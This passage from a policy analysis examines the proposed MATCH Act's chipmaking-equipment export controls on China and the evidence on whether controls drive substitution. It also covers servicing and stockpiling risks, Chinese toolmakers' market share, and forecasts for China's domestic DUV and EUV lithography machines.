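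Opponents add that toolmakers spend part of this revenue on research, so lost sales in China would weaken the companies that keep the allies ahead. The effect on research depends on whether other buyers replace the Chinese ones. ASML's finance chief told investors in July 2024 that the company models world demand for wafers and has no separate assumption for China, according to CSIS. If chip production moves elsewhere, tool orders should follow, and this is more likely in 2026, with tools scarce worldwide, than it was in 2023. Replacement orders are less likely for mature chips, because foreign chipmakers fear Chinese overcapacity.

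### The case for it

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports a country-wide ban, argues that American toolmakers face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese competitors selling to the same fabs, and that Chinese buyers can get around entity-based controls through front companies. A country-wide ban would remove the need to identify each front company, at least for the tools it covers. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Ricketts's office, presents the bill as a way to close loopholes in servicing and to stop China buying "chokepoint" tools that it cannot build itself.

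The inequality is clearest in servicing. According to ChinaTalk, KLA, Lam and Applied Materials cannot service tools at advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The Select Committee's sales data also support the complaint, since they show the American firms losing business with restricted customers and the two allied firms gaining it. In ChinaTalk's account, Washington tightened its own rules first because it assumed the allies would follow, and many in Congress think the allies have had enough time to do so.

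But the revised bill would itself treat the companies unequally. Tom's Hardware reported that the ban on immersion DUV machines was the only country-wide ban left after the April changes. ASML and Nikon make these machines, and no American company does. The sponsors had dropped the ban on cryogenic etching tools, which would also have cost Lam sales. The bill would still treat American and allied firms more equally at the named chipmakers, but its main new prohibition would apply to Dutch and Japanese exports.

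Supporters can answer the warning about Chinese substitutes by arguing that China would build its own tools whatever Washington did, and that controls can slow that work. As introduced, the bill treats Chinese toolmakers' sites as covered facilities, so it would cut off foreign parts and services that Naura, AMEC and SMEE could use to improve their machines.

### Whether controls cause substitution

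Gregory Allen's 2024 study for CSIS is the fullest attempt to test whether export controls make China replace foreign tools faster. It shows that the goal came first. A Chinese plan of 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The roadmap of September 2015 set targets for particular tools:

| Target in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Half of tools for 90–32 nm chips made in China | 2020 |
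| Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China | 2020 |
| 30% of tools for 20–14 nm chips made in China | 2025 |
| Domestic production of immersion DUV machines | 2025 |
| Domestic production of EUV machines | 2030 |

The modern American controls began in April 2018, when Washington restricted chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Beijing was already funding toolmaking by then, and a state fund had invested in AMEC in 2015.

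The study also includes data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. This spending rose extremely fast from 2015, both before and after the controls began. After 2021 the growth rate fell somewhat, although spending still rose by large amounts each year. If the broad controls of October 2022 had set off a boom, the growth rate should have risen.

CSIS offers two explanations for the slowdown. The first is that by 2022 the Chinese government and chipmakers may already have been about as committed to domestic tools as they could be, so the new controls added little motivation while making it harder for Chinese toolmakers to obtain foreign parts and expertise. Until then, American firms could legally sell them most of what they needed from abroad. The second is that Chinese fabs may have spent so much on stockpiling foreign tools that they temporarily ordered fewer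 domestic ones.

These explanations for Chinese toolmakers' slower growth imply opposite effects for the MATCH Act. If losing foreign help slowed the toolmakers, cutting off more of it should slow them further, as supporters hope. If imports displaced domestic orders, a ban on imports would give those orders to Chinese companies, as ASML warns. Both explanations could be true for different tools. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies get larger, which could explain part of the slowdown.

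The best evidence that controls encourage substitution comes from YMTC. In 2019 the memory maker began a campaign to replace American suppliers. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time, and the company formed several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC yet, so CSIS attributes the campaign to fear of future ones.

YMTC's campaign also weakens the test based on research spending. If companies react to the threat of controls, growth from 2018 to 2022 may already include an effect of the ZTE case, so those years are not a clean baseline for what followed. Only the growth from 2015 to early 2018 clearly had other causes, and a few early years of growth from a low base are weak evidence of what would have happened later.

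Comparing industries also doesn't show whether export controls spurred China's toolmakers to greater effort. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, and grew its electric car industry, without American export controls. In September 2024 the research firm Bernstein judged that China would probably beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and manufacturing chips, but might miss those for chipmaking tools. CSIS concludes that technical difficulty predicts China's progress better than export controls do. But governments chose to control tools that China found hard to make, so one would expect slow progress on them whether or not the controls spurred more effort.

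The data also leave out some of the most relevant companies, because the Chinese lithography company SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries do not publish their research spending. Huawei has faced some of the harshest controls, so its response could be the largest. Naura's figures are too broad, since they include research on batteries and solar equipment. CSIS says its data cannot establish which explanation is right.

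Allen still concludes that no American policy would persuade Beijing to give up on domestic chipmaking tools, so Washington should make that goal as costly as possible. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he argues, China would buy them, copy them and go on funding its own. His argument is convincing about the Chinese government but less so about individual fabs, which can share the goal and still buy the foreign machine because it works better. YMTC's campaign shows that a fab's purchases can change when its managers think foreign supply is at risk.

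### How long machines would run without outside service

Limits on servicing could affect machines already in China, including any reserve that CXMT and YMTC have built up, whereas a sales ban would not. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate tools, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think all the tools at China's most advanced fabs would stop working within a year without this help, but it does not name the experts or give failure rates.

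ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who service the tools in China are Chinese, and ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally or through subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, the fabs could hire the same people, probably at higher pay. Specialists from the Netherlands do some of the harder repairs and would be more difficult to replace.

Parts are a bigger problem than labour. An immersion machine's light source is an excimer laser, which wears out. The main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether either company could still deliver lasers to a Chinese fab once ASML had to stop work there. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply a replacement, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many tool parts. Fabs may also have large stocks of spares from the buying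 surge.

A fab that could no longer repair a foreign etching or deposition tool could often buy a Chinese one. ChinaTalk considers Chinese machines for these steps at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers per hour, and Chinese companies would struggle to replace whole fleets quickly. China has no lithography machine comparable to ASML's in volume production. If ASML's machines did fail, ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years.

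A servicing ban would most likely reduce capacity gradually, starting with the most advanced chips. Making those chips involves multipatterning, which depends on precise alignment. A machine slightly out of calibration might be useless for that work but still good enough for coarser layers. Fabs could also strip some machines for parts, as some already do. Nobody has published the repair records needed to estimate how quickly capacity would fall.

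Machines not yet installed may be more vulnerable to a servicing ban than ones already in use. The bill's definition of servicing includes installation and calibration, so a fab with an immersion machine still in its crates would have to set it up without ASML's help. A strict rule would make a reserve of such machines much less valuable, though the reserve would keep most of its value under a licence rule that the Commerce Department applied generously.

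### Buying before the deadline

The bill addresses the risk that a deadline could prompt more stockpiling. As introduced, it lets officials extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allied governments are taking concrete steps to adopt matching controls. Officials must certify that the delay serves national security despite the risk that China will "further stockpile" tools, and report what they have done to prevent it.

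Chinese buyers have had much longer than 150 days to prepare. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, almost 14 months after Baumgartner introduced it. With the full extension it would fall in late August. The Dutch rule of 2023 gave buyers only six months.

Even so, a rush like the one in late 2023 would be harder to repeat. If delivery took 18 months, as it did for ASML's customers in 2023, a machine ordered on the day the bill was introduced would arrive too late even with the extension. Chinese customers with older orders could ask for earlier delivery, but ASML has less room to move orders forward than it did then. Spare parts may be easier to get in time, and a fab that expects to lose ASML's engineers has good reason to buy parts first.

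## What Chinese toolmakers can and cannot supply

If foreign machines stopped arriving, Chinese fabs could replace some with domestic models fairly quickly and others hardly at all. Chinese companies sell etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing tools in large numbers, but they delivered their first immersion lithography machines only in 2026, and chipmakers are still testing them.

### The main companies

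Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, makes etching, deposition, heat-treatment and cleaning tools. The Beijing city government controls it through a holding company. AMEC, in Shanghai, specialises in etching and also sells deposition tools. State investors own large stakes in AMEC, but none controls it. KrASIA reported record revenue and profits for 2025 at the top Chinese suppliers, led by Naura. AMEC's revenue was more than five times its 2020 level, and that of Piotech, a smaller deposition specialist, was about 13 times, according to Nikkei figures in Tom's Hardware. Full-year accounts for 2026 are not due until spring 2027.

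The lithography companies are much smaller and publish little. SMEE has been the state's main hope in lithography since its founding in 2002. The only machines it has sold steadily are i-line models, an old type that uses 365-nanometre light, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* puts its share of the world i-line market at 4%. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) covers the rest of SMEE's record. A 248-nanometre model earned about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. A 193-nanometre machine for 90 nm chips, first built in 2011, has had no commercial sales. In 2025 SMEE moved its one successful business, machines for packaging finished chips, into a new company called AMIES and kept the work on DUV and EUV.

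SiCarrier was founded in 2021 and is backed by the Shenzhen city government. Its lithography affiliate, Yuliangsheng, started in Shanghai about a year later. The AI Futures Project describes SiCarrier as a Huawei spin-off that employs many former Huawei engineers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huawei denies any affiliation.

Huawei coordinates much of the work on DUV machines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that the company has a "project management role", and that a prototype achieves nothing until thousands of suppliers and customers work together. Huawei's investment arm, Habo, has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by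 End-2026* (2026). Huawei also tests the new machines on its own production lines and encourages SMIC to do the same, and this access to working fabs may matter more to the toolmakers than Huawei's money.

The state supplies most of the long-term funding. The third phase of its national chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) and explicitly targets lithography. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing also unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The rule is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply it. Domestic suppliers already provide more than half of the equipment at YMTC's third fab in Wuhan. Before 2022, American suppliers alone provided about half of YMTC's equipment.

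### Market share abroad and at home

In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) measured Chinese companies' share of the world market for each type of tool. The largest gains between 2024 and 2025 were in ion implanters, up 2.8 percentage points, and deposition tools, up 2.4 points. The gain in implanters reversed five years of decline. Etching and cleaning tools also contributed to the growth. Chinese companies lost market share in every major category of tool for assembling, testing and packaging chips. An earlier CSET analysis found that one or two companies often led China's progress in a category.

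Chinese toolmakers sell mostly to Chinese fabs, so their share of the world market understates their share at home. China accounted for 37% of world spending on tools in 2025. If that percentage were the same for every type of tool, and Chinese toolmakers sold only in China, dividing their world share for each type by 0.37 would give their share of purchases in China. The table compares the results with estimates from the research firm Yole Group.

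| Type of tool | Share of world market, 2025 (CSET) | Implied share of purchases in China | Yole's estimate for China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer polishing | 12.6% | 34% | over 30% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 28% | over 30% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 26% | over 30% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 0.5% | mostly machines for packaging |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well. Yole puts the Chinese share at only about 12% in ion implantation, inspection and the machines that apply light-sensitive coatings.

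Tom's Hardware, citing DIGITIMES, gives a higher overall figure. It says 35% of the tools Chinese fabs were using in 2025 were domestic, up from 25% a year earlier and above the official target of 30%. The figure probably describes new purchases. If the number of installed tools had grown by 15% during the year, the domestic share could have risen ten points only if every new tool was Chinese, but China imported a record amount that year. Even as a share of purchases, 35% is hard to reconcile with Yole's estimates, unless Chinese companies are far above 30% in their best categories. Counting machines instead of dollars would also raise the figure, since lithography machines are few and very expensive. The same article puts the domestic share of lithography at 18%, which must include packaging machines or simple older models if CSET's figure is even roughly right.

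Foreign toolmakers could lose share in China without losing sales. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on wafer-processing tools to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). If the domestic share rose from a third to a half in that time, Chinese toolmakers' sales would double to about $30 billion, while foreign toolmakers' sales would stay at about $30 billion.

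### Who is building the immersion machines

In late July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later a Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has no website. Its registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) comes from two state-owned shareholders. Its first customers were to be SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.

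In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, and that SMIC and Huawei were testing its model. TrendForce noted that this target was higher than the one in July and that the reports named different producers.

The two companies are most likely part of one programme. Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and company and recruitment records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address. The Financial Times described SMEE as supporting Yuliangsheng's work. According to *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026), people in the South Korean chip industry think China gathered engineers from companies under US restrictions into a new one to get around those restrictions. That would explain why one project appears under several names.

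The reports differ on where the parts came from. According to the July reports, most were Chinese and some critical ones were Japanese, while the September report described German lenses. The programme could be building several versions, since Yuliangsheng has more than one prototype. Only one unnamed source has linked Aishengna to the machines, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Still, adding the two targets together to get 17 machines in 2026 would be a mistake. If Aishengna had delivered five by July, the same production line could plausibly reach a total of 12 by December.

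SMEE may also have its own design, the SSA800, a 28 nm immersion machine it has worked on for years. The AI Futures Project says the machine exists mostly in statements and rumours. SMEE said at the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2026 that its 28 nm system was in the last stage of customer testing, according to a post on the Chinese financial site East Money cited by TrendForce. SMEE staff at the fair also said that the company's machines were in mass production with "double-digit" sales growth, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026*. If the immersion model was still in testing, that growth must have come from simpler machines. It is unclear whether the SSA800 and Yuliangsheng's machine are now the same product.

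### From a delivered machine to volume production

ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares this with five from China, or about 4% of ASML's total. Twelve Chinese machines would be 9%. ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The first increase would allow about 170 machines in 2027, when China plans to make 20. Bank of America estimates that ASML would lose only 2.4% of its revenue even if China met that target, 박 reports.

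These comparisons treat every machine as equal, but a fab cares about how many good wafers it gets:

good wafers per day = wafers per hour × hours running × share of wafers without serious defects

If a Chinese machine exposed half as many wafers per hour as an ASML model and ran 60% of the time instead of 90%, it would process a third as many wafers. Twenty such machines would then do the work of about seven ASML machines, before counting any loss of yield. Nobody outside the programme has published the real values. Reuters' source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. All About Industries, a trade publication, found too little information to judge whether the machine meets a fab's requirements.

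Alignment matters most for advanced chips, because multipatterning depends on it. The error between exposures must stay within a few nanometres for months, even as the machine heats up, its parts wear and engineers replace them. A prototype can pass a demonstration without meeting that standard. After the July reports, JPMorgan's analysts similarly said that what matters is yield, alignment, speed and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs".

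Accounts of the tests at SMIC differ. Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* says SMIC is using multipatterning on Yuliangsheng's 28 nm machine to make 7 nm-class chips. TrendForce, summarising the same Financial Times report, says engineers are testing the machine on simpler chips, with advanced AI chips as the eventual goal. SMIC may be doing both, but it still relies on ASML for production.

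Lens supply could limit output before any of these problems does. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the Financial Times' sources suggested the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. That market might supply enough lenses for a dozen machines, but it is an unreliable source for 20 or more machines a year. Chinese light sources seem closer to ready, since RSLaser has already supplied some for SMEE's older DUV machines.

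### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype EUV machine that generates EUV light but has not made a working chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-run project, with Huawei heavily involved, had finished the machine early that year. It fills almost an entire factory floor. The builders used parts from older ASML machines and from the second-hand market, and about 100 recent graduates took components apart to learn how to copy them. People in the project said building the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

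The AI Futures Project compares the prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC first made 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, so at the same pace China would do so between 2037 and 2039. TrendForce reports that the bank UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within ten years.

Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in October 2026 that China still depended on DUV while researchers worked on EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026). Huawei isn't counting on an early EUV breakthrough and is rearranging circuits to shorten the wires between them, which can make a chip faster without finer printing.

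### The mid-2030s forecast

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate when China will have domestic DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial use. It started from dates in China's development and added the time that ASML or the wider industry needed to reach that stage.

| Starting point in China | Precedent | Years needed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE's founding, 2002 | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | 2032 |
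| SMEE's first 248 nm-light machine, 2011 | ASML's first such machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's models of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | 2033 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's models of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | 2036 |

The estimates cluster around 2035. The group presents them as a baseline to adjust and lists reasons to expect faster or slower progress. China can avoid ASML's dead ends, hire its former staff, copy its machines and steal its secrets, but ASML had the world's best chipmakers as partners and much more experienced suppliers than China has.

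The two estimates that start from SMEE seem weak to me as a guide to technical difficulty. 

They include many years when nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips, because the industry was moving through older generations one at a time. A country that knows the target from the start could get there sooner. The estimates that start from Yuliangsheng's prototype avoid most of this problem, but they depend on a guess about which ASML model it resembles and on the history of a single company.

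When the July reports appeared, the forecast was about a month old and already took account of SMIC's tests of a 28 nm machine and Yuliangsheng's plan to begin mass production as early as 2027. ChinaTechNews presented the reports as an embarrassment for the forecast, but starting in 2026 is slightly ahead of that plan, and five machines in testing are far short of large-scale 7 nm production.

UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. This forecast sounds much more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's because the two have different end points. UBS puts China's technology at ASML's 2004 level, three years further back than the AI Futures Project does. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and the first model of its main immersion line, the NXT:1950i, in 2009. At that pace, China would have a solid immersion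 machine in about five years and would need several more to make 7 nm chips with it in volume. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic than either, and predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

To meet the AI Futures Project's milestone, a Chinese fab would have to sell 7 nm chips in quantity and use Chinese machines to print their fine layers. A 28 nm production line would not count, and neither would a 7 nm line that used Chinese machines for the coarse layers and ASML's for the fine ones. The group sets no minimum number of machines or wafers, so people could disagree about when the milestone has been met. A fab could also meet it with machines that were assembled in China but still depend on foreign parts, such as Zeiss lenses. Repeat orders from SMIC would be better evidence of progress than another announcement, because SMIC would know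 from its own tests how well the machines work.

### Small firms, rival camps and foreign parts

Senior figures from SMIC, YMTC and Naura have publicly called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware. They want a national effort to build a Chinese ASML. An article in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, which appears to be part of the same appeal, proposed stable production of 14 nm chips on domestic tools and a trial 7 nm line using only Chinese equipment. The AI Futures Project thinks those goals would put large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s.

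Too many Chinese companies sell similar etching and deposition tools. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers were undercutting one another to win orders that once went to foreign suppliers, and that their profit margins were suffering. Fabs pay less as a result, but the toolmakers have less to spend on research. Mergers would help them fund it, although competition gives fabs a second supplier if one company's tool performs poorly.

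Lithography needs consolidation more, because each project requires years of work with suppliers and fabs. Aishengna has moved toward this by absorbing teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Huawei's leading role makes further consolidation harder in some ways. American Affairs, a US policy journal, reports that other chip companies are wary of Huawei's growing power, and that SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs on ASML machines pushed beyond their intended limits, often with poor yields.

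Fabs have also been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had approved the existing machines but no chipmaker dared to run them. SMIC's tests suggest this is changing, at least where export rules leave a fab few alternatives.

A lithography machine built entirely in China would still need foreign materials. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating used in immersion lithography, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the coating comes from Japan, so the Japanese government could still interrupt production at a fab that no longer needed ASML's machines.
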